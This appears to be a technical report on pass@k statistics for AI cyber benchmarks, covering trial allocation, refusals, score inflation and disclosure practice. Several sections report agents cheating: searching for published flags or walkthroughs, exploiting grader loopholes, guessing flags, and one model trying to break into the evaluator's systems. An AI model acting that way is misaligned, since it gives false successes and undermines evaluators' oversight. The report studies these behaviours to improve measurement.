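Kazdan and colleagues compared the beta-binomial method with others using existing data with 10,000 attempts on each of roughly 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking. They gave each method a small part of the data and compared its predictions with the results from all 10,000 attempts. The beta-binomial predictions were the closest across models and datasets. None of the data came from agents working on hacking tasks.

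This method has a serious problem on cyber benchmarks. A Beta distribution with positive parameters has no group of tasks with p exactly zero, so the predicted score always approaches 100% as k grows. The invented mixed benchmark's score never exceeds 60%, but with 40 tasks and five trials each, nobody could tell it apart from the Beta benchmark with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7. An evaluator who extrapolated from that fit would predict 81% at 100 trials, 21 points too high. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited data, the prediction can be wrong if the benchmark's success rates don't follow a Beta distribution.

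### Using the other tasks to judge one task

The fitted distribution also gives a more realistic estimate of p for a task that the agent has never solved. The distribution of p over all tasks is the Bayesian prior, which is what we believe about a task before seeing any trials on it. After s successes in n trials, the updated distribution is a Beta with parameters a + s and b + n − s.

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, ten failures lower the expected success rate on a task to 2.7%, and the chance that the agent solves it at least once in ten further trials is about 18%. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, these figures would be 8.3% and 48% after the same ten failures. The choice of prior matters a lot when there are no successes, so there is good reason to estimate it from the other tasks.

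Hierarchical models extend this idea to several benchmarks and AI models at once. Seah and colleagues fitted such models in the joint exercise using HiBayES, AISI's statistical framework. A beta-binomial model with tasks grouped by benchmark fitted their data best. It used information from both AI models to estimate each one, and allowed for differences in temperature, token limit, prompt and tools. In such a model, ten failures on a Cybench task lead to a lower estimate of p than ten failures on an InterCode task, because the agents did far worse on Cybench overall. Seah and colleagues studied average success rates and the effects of the settings, but the same kind of model could also predict pass@k.

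### Where to spend the extra trials

Most evaluators give every task the same number of trials. Kazdan and colleagues show that this is inefficient for estimating pass@k. For a simple estimator that plugs in the observed success rates, they find that the best number of trials for a task is proportional to

√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1))

When estimating pass@k, the tasks that should be repeated most are those the agent solves with probability p = 1/(2k). That is 50% for pass@1 and 5% for pass@10. For pass@10, a task the agent solves 5% of the time should get about seven times as many trials as one it solves 30% of the time.

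The evaluator doesn't know p in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues give the next trial to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest trials. In simulations, this rule clearly beat equal allocation when a benchmark had many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. On the real datasets, they found it difficult to separate the rule's benefit from that of the beta-binomial fit.

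The rule assumes that the agent has some chance of solving every task. If one task is broken, the agent never solves it, so once the agent has solved every other task at least once, the rule assigns all remaining trials to the broken one. Because a trial on a cyber task can cost $10 or more, an evaluator would need to cap the number of trials per task.

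## Can extra trials raise a score without showing more skill?

Extra trials can raise a best-of-k score without any added skill, because a task counts as solved if any of the k trials succeeds, even through a shortcut. Agents on cyber benchmarks have looked up published solutions, found answers that the evaluators left in the test environment by mistake, and passed the automatic check without doing the intended task. An agent with a 2% chance of such a false success on each trial has an 18% chance of at least one in ten trials and a 45% chance in thirty.

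### How false successes add up

Suppose each trial on a task has probability q of a genuine success and probability f of a false one. After k trials, the agent has genuinely solved the task with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, but the benchmark marks it as solved with probability 1 − (1 − q − f)^k. The table shows the difference between these two probabilities, in percentage points, when f is 2%.

| Genuine success rate per trial | 1 trial | 10 trials | 30 trials |
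|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 18.3 | 45.5 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 16.7 | 33.9 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

With one trial, a 2% false-success rate makes the score 2 points too high on every kind of task. With more trials, the error disappears on tasks the agent can solve, because it would eventually have solved them anyway, and grows on tasks it can't. On the invented mixed benchmark, where the agent has no chance on 40% of the tasks, false successes raise pass@1 from 30% to 32% and pass@10 from 58.9% to 66.5%. Without them the score could never exceed 60%, but with them it would reach 78% after 30 trials.

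These figures assume that the agent is equally likely to find a shortcut on every task, which is the worst case for a given average rate. If the 2% came entirely from one task in 50 where the agent always used a loophole, the score would be at most 2 points too high for any k.

A task's first success is more likely to be false if it comes on a later trial. On the mixed benchmark, 6% of the tasks newly marked as solved on the first trial are false successes. On the eleventh trial, 73% are, because nearly all the remaining tasks are impossible. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?*. Human experts checked answers that had passed an automatic verifier and rejected 28% of them on problems where the model needed two attempts to pass, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight.

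Weaker models may also produce more false successes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked them with a larger hidden set of tests. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Some models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-try accuracy even with unlimited tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicates the link between accuracy and false successes on three programming benchmarks. That link doesn't seem to extend to shortcuts on hacking tasks, where two investigations in 2026 found no clear relation between a model's skill and how often it tried to cheat.

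### Shortcuts in cyber evaluations

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published a review of old evaluation transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. CAISI used language models to flag possible cheating in the transcripts, and human reviewers then confirmed each successful case. In 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts, the agent had solved the task by finding the flag or a published walkthrough online. CAISI attributes three of these cases to GPT-5 and one to o3, and found none for the other models it checked.

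The rate was much higher, at 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. In these cases, agents caused the required effect on the target without exploiting the vulnerability named in the task. If every task had the same 4.8% chance, ten trials per task would produce at least one false success on 39% of tasks. But the chances varied widely between tasks, because several models had found loopholes in the same few of the 15 tasks. CAISI describes both measured rates as lower bounds.

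Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found far more cheating on Cybench. They ran 22 models once each on 23 tasks of medium difficulty, gave the agents web search, and at first set no rules against using it to find solutions. The average pass rate, which counts every correct flag, was 41.5%. The average solve rate, which counts only passes with no sign of cheating, was 26.1%. Of the 210 passes, 78 involved cheating, and only one of the 22 models never tried to cheat.

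The researchers attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, but cheating probably raised the score by less than that. They counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the challenge by name, whether or not it found the solution. An agent that did find the solution might also have solved the task without it. When the researchers told agents to solve the tasks legitimately, the solve rate rose to 36.0% and cheated passes fell to 30 of 204. GPT-5.4 had two clean solves in ten passes without the instruction and nine in eleven with it. A stricter warning cut cheated passes to 11 of 185, with a solve rate of 34.4%. The agents' solve rate without cheating therefore seems closer to 35% than to 26%.

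The rate without instructions was 15.4% of all runs, still much higher than CAISI's 0.3%, which was also a share of all runs. Kouremetis and colleagues used newer models, supplied search tools and applied a broader definition, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much each of these differences mattered.

AISI measured attempts to cheat, successful or not, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. An automated monitor searched the records of its cyber tests for actions that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each of five models. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of its runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates for the others were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol,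 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

These rates can't go into the formula for f, because most of the attempts may have failed. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat.

In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems. If agents look for shortcuts mainly when they are stuck, false successes will be most common on the hardest tasks, where extra trials inflate the score most. There is little evidence that they do, however, and Kouremetis and colleagues found that cheating could begin at almost any point in a run, including the first few steps.

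None of the three investigations measured how false successes accumulate as k increases. Doing so would require running each task repeatedly and labeling each success as genuine or false.

### Which false successes repeat

Memorised solutions, guessable answers and faulty graders can be treated like deliberate shortcuts. Each gives the agent some chance f of a pass it didn't earn, and the effect of extra trials depends on whether f is close to 100% on a few tasks or small on many.

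A solution that the model memorised in training will probably help in nearly every trial. It raises pass@1 and pass@k by about the same amount, so running more trials can't reveal the memorisation. A half-remembered solution may help in only some trials, in which case it contributes to the rise in pass@k as k grows.

Of the ways to score without skill, guessing gains the most from extra trials, because guesses vary from trial to trial. It matters little when the answer is a long random string. CAISI found that every model it examined had tried to guess flags on Cybench, some in most of their trials, but no guess had succeeded. On a task with a short or predictable answer, the chance of a correct guess would grow with the number of trials and the number of submissions per trial.

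A leaked answer or a loophole in the grader is there in every trial, but the agent may find it in only some of them. For example, CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file where it didn't belong. The affected task can go from unsolved to solved as k rises, but the fault doesn't raise scores on other tasks, because they don't share it.

Online lookups can affect any task with a published solution. Each trial gives the agent another chance to search for the solution and find it, so lookups come closest to the worst case in the table.

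Graders can also reject correct work, sometimes on every trial. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight benchmarks that test security knowledge with questions, not agent tasks. One benchmark's software stopped reading at the first line break, which came before any answer in the model Qwen3.6's output. Fixing the fault raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points. Best-of-k scoring would not have helped, because the software would have cut off every trial before the answer.

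### Refusals, crashes and timeouts

A trial can also fail for reasons unrelated to skill, such as the model declining the task, the software crashing, or a slow server using up the time limit. Counting such trials as failures lowers pass@1 in proportion to how often they occur. The effect on pass@k depends on whether these failures occur on the same tasks each time.

Take an agent that solves every task 30% of the time when it tries, but refuses in half of all trials:

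| Pattern of refusals | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 97.2% |
| Each trial has a 50% chance of a refusal | 15.0% | 80.3% |
| The agent always refuses half the tasks and never the others | 15.0% | 48.6% |

The same arithmetic applies to crashes. More trials reduce the effect of false failures on a best-of-k score but add false successes, so the two kinds of random error don't cancel.

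Refusals can be consistent across trials or vary between them. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* ran five trials of 20 security challenges per model. In its 2026 results, some models refused every time in one setting, and GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time in another. The overall rate doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 refused the same challenges in each trial. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests biological research tasks, reports that refusals were inconsistent between runs.

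Evaluators also disagree about how to score refused trials. Kassianik and colleagues count a refused Cybench trial as a failure and publish the refusal rate separately, and CWE-bench also counts blocked requests as failures. *BioSecBench-Refusal* instead leaves refused and crashed runs out of the pass rate. In the example above, leaving out refusals would give both patterns a pass@1 of 30%, but in the last row that would mean dropping half the benchmark. Two models that refuse different tasks would then be scored on different sets of tasks.

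Counting refusals as failures measures how the model performs as supplied, while excluding them comes closer to measuring its skill. To work out both, a reader needs the outcome of every trial on each task.

Refusals can be hard to identify. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, ran Cybench's 40 tasks ten times each and got unexpectedly low scores. In a sample of transcripts, they found that the agent had sometimes declined key steps or stopped halfway. A search for typical phrases missed some clear refusals because the models worded them in many ways. Other failures can also be mistaken for refusals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) withdraws an earlier draft's figure of 42% for one model's refusals, which turned out to be outages at the model's provider.

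Rerunning crashed trials can give some tasks extra trials without anyone noticing. AISI warns about this in *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software, Inspect. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 30% of trials, fails in 35% and crashes in 35% because of a bug in its own scaffold. If the evaluator reruns each crashed trial once, the reported pass@1 rises from 30% to 40.5%. AISI recommends checking whether the rerun trials have noticeably different results from the rest.

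When the time limit is part of the test, an agent that runs out of time has failed under that limit. But a trial that times out because of delays on the evaluator's own servers provides no evidence about the agent.

### Removing false successes from the score

The most direct remedy is to review the transcripts and count only genuine solves. The draw-counting formula still works if c is the number of genuine solves. Suppose an agent passes 3 of 10 trials on a task, but two of the passes used a shortcut. Excluding those two lowers pass@5 from 91.7% to 50% and pass@1 from 30% to 10%. The lower figures may be too low, because the agent might have solved the task in those two trials without the shortcut. Publishing both scores, as Kouremetis and colleagues do, gives readers a range.

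Any detector will miss some false successes, and these misses add up over repeated trials. If review catches 80% of false successes, a 2% rate per trial falls to 0.4%, which still leaves an 11% chance of at least one undetected false success in 30 trials. An evaluator who triples the number of trials therefore needs a detector with about a third of the miss rate to keep the same error rate on impossible tasks.

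Current detectors make many mistakes. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their language-model judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. They added a search for suspicious patterns, a second look by the judge, and human review of the remaining disagreements. In the mathematics study by Rao and colleagues, human experts rejected 49% of the late passes, while one language-model judge rejected 24% and another 13%.

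Asking the model doesn't solve the problem, because the models AISI tested described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 gave no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when they had the intended solution to compare with the agent's. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI also recommends stating clear rules in the task prompt, marking runs that break them as failures, and limiting internet access. Its own cyber evaluations now allow agents to install software and visit selected sites. Banning internet access completely would block more shortcuts, but it would also block legitimate uses, such as reading documentation, and could make the agent look less capable than it is.

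Held-out tasks, which evaluators never publish, prevent the agent from memorising or looking up the solutions, but they don't protect against leaked files or faulty graders. CAISI's internal CVE-Bench included private tasks but had the highest rate of successful cheating in CAISI's review.

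## How many trials do developers and evaluators report?

Developers and evaluators have run from one to 30 trials per task in recent cyber tests. Some publish only pass@1, and others publish only a best-of-k score. A reader usually can't calculate one score from the other without the results for each task.

### Early practice

Cybench gave agents up to three trials per task, and NYU CTF gave them five. AI companies soon ran more. OpenAI ran 16 trials per task for o3 and reported pass@12, while Anthropic ran 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The UK and US AI Safety Institutes reported pass@10 in their joint test of OpenAI's o1.

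A score like pass@12 shows very little about how often a model succeeds. Under the draw-counting formula, a task solved in one of 16 trials scores 75%, a task solved in two scores 95%, and a task solved in five or more scores 100%. A model that solves every task in 5 of 16 trials therefore has the same pass@12 as a model that never fails.

OpenAI has since published both pass@1 and pass@5 in at least one case, in its card for GPT-5.5. On AISI's expert-level tasks, the four extra trials added 23.8 percentage points.

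### Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Cybench

Anthropic was still running 30 trials per task when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Secondary sources differ on which metric the model's Cybench score refers to. AI World reports about 100% on pass@30, while notes published on GitHub about Anthropic's results list 100% on pass@1, measured over 30 trials per task.

A perfect pass@30 is a much weaker result than a perfect pass@1. With 30 trials on each of 37 tasks, a perfect pass@30 requires as few as 37 successes, one per task, while a perfect pass@1 requires all 1,110 trials to succeed. An agent with only a 20% chance of solving each task on any given trial would have a more than 95% chance of a perfect pass@30.

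Both descriptions trace back to Anthropic, which published two different results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives an average pass@1 of 0.93 on 37 of the 40 tasks, and 100% success with 30 trials. In April, Anthropic revised its older models' scores in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, after discovering that its grader had marked some successful submissions as wrong. It also now used 35 tasks. According to the GitHub notes, Opus 4.6 has a pass@1 of 1.00 in the new chart.

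| Model | pass@1 in the February cards (37 tasks) | pass@1 in the April card (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The February result is therefore correctly described as "100% pass@30" and the April result as "100% pass@1". The April figure measures the model better because it corrects a known fault.

Dropping two tasks explains only part of the correction. A pass@1 of 0.93 implies about 78 failures in 1,110 trials. Since the model had solved every task at least once, the two tasks that Anthropic later left out can account for at most 58 of them. If Anthropic regraded the same trials, most of the other failures must have been successes that the grader had rejected. The grading fault lowered Opus 4.6's pass@1 by several points but didn't affect its pass@30, because the grader still accepted at least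 one of the 30 trials on each task.

Both secondary accounts also draw a doubtful comparison with Mythos Preview. AI World contrasts Opus 4.6, which needed many tries, with Mythos Preview, which scored 100% on the first. After the correction, that contrast disappears. The GitHub notes have the corrected scores but add that Mythos Preview needed only 10 trials where Opus 4.6 needed 30. It didn't need fewer trials. Anthropic just ran fewer, which makes the evidence for Mythos Preview weaker. Ten successes in ten trials on one task are compatible with a success rate as low as 74%, while 30 in 30 put the lower bound at about 90%. (If the 1.00 for Opus 4.6 is rounded, up to five of its 1,050 trials could have failed.)

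Anthropic's February cards also show that best-of-30 scores do little to distinguish strong models. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 card reports a pass@30 of 100% on Cybench, the same as for Opus 4.6, although their pass@1 scores were 0.90 and 0.93. On Anthropic's wider set of CTF challenges, the two models solved the same number in each of the five categories with reported results, for a total of 45 of 49 each.

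It isn't clear which challenges those counts cover. The descriptions of the five categories add up to 58 challenges, not 49, and the network category has four challenges in its description but five in the results. The Sonnet 4.6 card doesn't explain either difference.

### Fewer trials on newer benchmarks

Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy for its best models and relies more on larger and harder tests, usually with fewer trials per task. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the model once on each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks and reported a pass@1 of 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. One trial per task is enough to estimate pass@1 on a benchmark this large, because the standard error is only about one percentage point. But single trials can't show whether the model would solve the 17% of tasks it failed if it had more attempts.

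The same card describes a test on Firefox 147 in which the model had to turn known crashes into working exploits. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and ran five trials from each, 250 in all, scoring every trial 0, 0.5 or 1. Nearly every successful trial relied on the same two flaws, whichever category it started from, so the categories were closer to 50 versions of one task than to 50 separate tasks. A pass@5 averaged over them would therefore be a poor measure of how many different flaws the model could exploit. To address this, Anthropic repeated the test without the two flaws, and concluded that Mythos Preview could use four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 only one.

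An earlier result on Firefox shows why the number of attempts matters. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, so it could do the task but failed about 99% of the time or more.

Anthropic's ExploitBench results include more detail. Each trial was limited to 300 turns, according to a Chinese version of the company's account on jixiaxue 知识库 (2026). The leaderboard chart shows the highest level the model reached on the 41 vulnerabilities, an average over all trials, and the amount spent, so readers can compare the best result with typical ones. However, the average isn't a pass@1 for the highest level, because it covers all 16 capabilities the benchmark scores.

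In later announcements, developers often compare models in a sentence or a single pair of percentages. The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all reported cyber evaluations, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, says that Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all reported cyber evaluations. Neither summary gives scores or numbers of trials, even though a model can be ahead on pass@1 and behind on pass@k.

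News coverage also tends to leave out the number of trials. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. The article doesn't give the number of tries per vulnerability. If 89.6% were a pass@5, the model's pass@1 could be from 36%, if all the vulnerabilities were equally hard to find, to 89.6%, if it found the same ones on every try. A single try per vulnerability seems more likely with a set this large, but this is a guess.

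### Tests by outside evaluators

Developers often give fewer details about other organisations' tests than about their own. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic says CAISI spent a week testing the model, both on hundreds of cyber challenges and as an assistant to human experts. Anthropic gives no success rate or number of trials, but says CAISI's analyses used tens of millions of tokens. If that is the total for the challenges, the average was at most about a million tokens per challenge, a fiftieth of what AISI allows for one trial on its CTF tasks.

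The Mythos Preview card has a similar gap. Anthropic reports that an unnamed outside partner found the model to be the first to complete one of the partner's private cyber ranges from start to finish, but not how many runs succeeded. The partner was probably AISI, whose post on The Last Ones gives the figure as 3 of 10 runs. Anthropic also says that performance was still improving at the token limit, but doesn't give the limit.

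AISI's own publications are more informative, usually giving the number of runs and the token limit, and sometimes the typical cost. Most of the tasks are private, so outsiders can't repeat the trials to fill in missing details.

Smaller developers use outside evaluators too. Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model and includes sections on offensive cyber skills and on an independent cyber evaluation by Irregular.

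### Why Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 74%

Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench for 117 trials each, three per task. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.0%, with a bootstrap interval of 87.2% to 99.2%, and Opus 4.8 averaged 74.4%, with an interval of 61.5% to 86.3%. The Opus 4.8 score looks strange next to Anthropic's results, in which the older Opus 4.6 scored 93% or 100%.

Much of the explanation is probably the spending cap of $2.10 per trial. From the records of the same trials, the researchers also worked out what each model would have scored with a cap of $0.80:

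| Model | Score at $0.80 | Score at $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

GPT-5.5 solved few additional tasks above $0.80. The number of tasks Opus 4.8 solved was still rising quickly between $0.80 and $2.10, so it would very likely have solved more with a higher cap. Its trials also cost more, averaging $0.81 in a second run in July, where it scored 76.2%, compared with $0.36 for GPT-5.5.

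Refusals explain only a small part of the low score. In the July run, the model refused in 5 of 117 trials. Had it succeeded in all five, its score would still have been only about 80%, with around 23 other failures. The total bill of $94.58 is large enough for all of those to have reached the spending cap, but Kassianik and colleagues don't report how many did, and they didn't test Opus 4.8 on Cybench with a higher cap. It is therefore unclear how much of the remaining gap the cap explains. The researchers also used different software from Anthropic and a different selection of tasks, and ended a trial at the first detected refusal.

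The bootstrap interval doesn't cover any of this, because it is calculated with the rules of the test held fixed. Lowering the cap to $0.80 moves Opus 4.8 to 55.6%, below the interval of 61.5% to 86.3% for the $2.10 cap. That interval is better read as a range for what Opus 4.8 can do on Cybench for $2.10 a try than as a range for the model's skill. GPT-5.5 was clearly the better choice for that purpose.

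Refusals mattered much more for other models. GPT-5.5 failed in 7 of its 117 trials, and the researchers' software classified all seven failures as refusals, so the model solved the task every time it didn't refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% in early July, when it refused in 106 of 117 trials. About two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, it scored 87.2% with the same tasks, number of trials and cap. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two runs, and one of the two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored lower after verification. Still, a model's name and the number of trials are not enough to identify a result.

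Technical faults had a smaller effect. Six of MiniMax M3's trials failed because of problems with the provider's service, and the researchers counted them as failures. Leaving them out would raise the model's score from 76.5% to about 81%.

### What a reader can work out

Kassianik and colleagues are unusually open about limits, refusals and costs, but the averages they report are not enough to calculate pass@3. Opus 4.8 failed 30 of 117 trials in the June run. Its pass@3 was 74.4%, the same as its pass@1, if those failures were concentrated on ten tasks, and 100% if it solved every task at least once. GPT-5.5 failed only seven trials, so its pass@3 was between 94.9% and 100%.

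Publishing two points on the curve helps but doesn't determine the rest. Opus 4.6's original pass@1 of 93% and pass@30 of 100% are compatible with a pass@2 anywhere from 93.8% to 99.7%.

The table lists the main evaluations whose reports give the number of trials. The last column shows only what the evaluators published with the score.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Trials per task | Scores | Limit per trial | Refusals and costs |
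|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Opus 4.6 card (Anthropic) | 37 of 40 | 30 | pass@1 and pass@30 | Not given | Refusals in general terms |
| Cybench, Mythos Preview card (Anthropic) | 35 of 40 | 10, or 30 for older models | pass@1 | Not given | Neither |
| CyberGym, Mythos Preview card (Anthropic) | 1,507 | 1 | pass@1 | Not given | Neither |
| Firefox 147, Mythos Preview card (Anthropic) | 50 | 5 | Grades of 0, 0.5 or 1 | Not given | Neither |
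| ExploitBench (jixiaxue 知识库) | 41 | 3 on each of two variants | Best level and average | 300 turns | Costs |
| CTF tasks (AISI) | 71 | 5 | pass@1 at each token limit | 50 million tokens | Average cost |
| Cybench (Kassianik and colleagues) | 39 | 3 | pass@1 | $2.10 | Both |

Full results don't take up much space. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* reports 98 runs of Opus 4.6 on 33 tasks, most of which involve analysing compiled programs. It gives the overall pass rate (65%) and total cost ($420.32), followed by each task's pass rate, number of runs, average cost and average time. Readers can calculate that a run cost $4.29 on average and a success about $6.60, and can use the per-task results to calculate pass@1 and pass@2.

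An evaluator that wants to keep its tasks secret could publish even less. If every task gets the same number of trials, the evaluator can report only how many tasks had no successes, one success, two successes and so on. For 39 tasks with three trials each, readers could calculate pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 from four numbers without learning anything about any individual task. They couldn't compare two models task by task, because that requires each model's results on each task.

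Cost is a weak reason to run very few trials on an easy benchmark. At the prices in the July run, ten trials of Opus 4.8 on each of the 39 Cybench tasks would cost about $315. Cost is a stronger reason to limit trials on AISI's tasks, where one trial costs around $10.

A developer may also test several versions of a model and report the best, a problem that is easier to miss. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic explains that many of its dangerous-capability evaluations use whichever training snapshot scored highest. This is cautious for a safety assessment, but it adds a second best-of-k selection to the one already in the score. In the earlier example of a 40-task benchmark with three trials per task, picking the best of four equally capable snapshots would raise the expected pass@1 by about 3 points through luck alone.

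To let a reader calculate and interpret both pass@1 and pass@k, a report should therefore disclose:

- which tasks the evaluator ran, and why it left any out
- the number of trials and successes for each task, or the number of tasks with each count of successes
- the limits on turns, tokens, time, money and submissions within a trial
- how many trials on each task ended in a refusal, a technical fault or a false success, how the evaluator scored them, and whether it reran any
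- the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and whether the score is the best of several versions
- the total cost of all trials, including the failed ones

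## Can the number of trials change which model looks stronger?

The number of trials can change which model ranks higher when one model solves a few tasks nearly every time and another solves more tasks but each one less often. On CWE-bench, the benchmark of security repairs, 5 of the 55 pairs of agents switch order between pass@1 and pass@4. Most pairs keep their order because stronger models tend to solve more tasks and solve them more often.

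### Two models that change places

In an invented example, Model A always solves the same 40% of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest. Model B can solve 80% of the tasks, but has only a 30% chance of solving each of them in a given trial.

| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 66.6% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 77.7% |

Model A leads by 16 points with one trial, but Model B leads by almost 38 with ten. The one-trial score measures how likely a model is to solve a task on the first try, while the ten-trial score measures how many tasks it solves for someone who can run it ten times on each and recognise a success. Model A is much better for someone who needs the model to succeed every time, since its pass^2 is 40% and B's is 7.2%.

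Pass@k depends only on how a model's success rates are spread over the tasks, so we can compare two models by sorting each one's rates from highest to lowest and matching them by position. If one model's rate is at least as high in every position, its pass@k is at least as high at every k, and the two curves can't cross. Here, A's rates are higher for the first 40% of positions and B's are higher for the next 40%, so a reversal is possible.

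### Reach, reliability and token use

Model B can solve more of the tasks (80%, against 40% for Model A), but Model A is more reliable on the tasks it can solve, succeeding in 100% of trials against Model B's 30%. Pass@1 is the product of these two rates, which is 40% for A and 24% for B. As k grows, reliability matters less and pass@k approaches the share of tasks the model can solve at all.

McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on AISI's 71 CTF tasks. For each model, they included only tasks within its reach, defined as those where at least two of five trials succeeded. They measured the share of successful trials and the number of output tokens per successful trial, then fitted each measure against the model's release date, allowing for task difficulty. They scaled release dates from 0 for the oldest of the ten models (o3, April 2025) to 1 for the newest (Claude Mythos Preview,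 April 2026), so each coefficient is the fitted change over that year on a task of average difficulty.

| Measure | Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.488 | The chance that a task is within reach rose by 49 points |
| Reliability | +0.218 | The share of successful trials on tasks within reach rose by 22 points |
| Output tokens per success (base-10 logarithm) | −0.599 | A success took about a quarter as many output tokens |

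Reach and reliability improved most on hard tasks. On a task where the other models' median success rate was 20 points above average, the gain in reach was about 15 points smaller, and there was almost no gain in reliability.

The token savings were also larger on hard tasks, although McFadyen and colleagues interpret the sign of that coefficient the opposite way. Their equation gives easier tasks higher difficulty values, so a positive interaction (+0.766 on the CTF tasks) means that savings shrink as tasks get easier. Their own check is consistent with this reading. On the easiest 27 tasks, which all ten models could solve, the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, a smaller saving than the average.

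The paper's general conclusion is that, across its six benchmarks taken together, progress came mainly from reach and reliability rather than efficiency. On the CTF tasks, efficiency improved too, and by more than on any of the other five benchmarks.

Newer models improved on both reach and reliability, so the pass@k curves of an old and a new model should seldom cross on these tasks. But the coefficients describe an average trend across only ten models, and two models of similar age can still differ the way A and B do.

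### What two successes in five can miss

The two-in-five rule is meant to exclude lucky successes, and it does so well. If an agent has a 2% chance per trial of a false success on a task it can't do, at least one of five trials will succeed 9.6% of the time, but two or more only 0.4% of the time. The disadvantage is that the rule also excludes many tasks the agent can do:

| Success rate per trial | At least one success in five | At least two successes in five |
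|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 47.2% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 81.3% |
| 80% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Under this rule, Model B's measured reach would average 37.7%, slightly below Model A's 40%, even though B can solve twice as many tasks. B's measured reliability would be about 48% instead of 30%, because the rule keeps only the tasks on which B happened to do well.

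The rule therefore makes measured reach depend partly on reliability. If a new model had a 50% success rate on every task where the old one had 20%, measured reach would rise from 26% to 81%, even though no task had become newly possible. Some of the 49-point gain in reach on the CTF tasks probably comes from better reliability, but the coefficients don't show how much. AISI could make this clearer by publishing how many tasks had each number of successes.

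### Reversals in measured results

CWE-bench is a good place to look for reversals because eleven agents made four attempts at the same 250 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's rank depends heavily on the measure. It is first of the eleven on pass^4, fourth on pass@1 and fifth on pass@4:

| Agent | pass^4 | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.8% | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.2% | 64.2% | 72.8% |
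| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36.8% | 57.6% | 73.6% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resembles Model B. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that it had mixed results on 92 tasks, compared with 44 for GPT-6 Astra, so extra attempts helped DeepSeek much more. DeepSeek's lead on pass@4 is only two tasks out of 250, which could easily be luck. The difference in mixed results is so large that it is unlikely to be luck, so GPT-6 Astra's advantage really does shrink as k grows.

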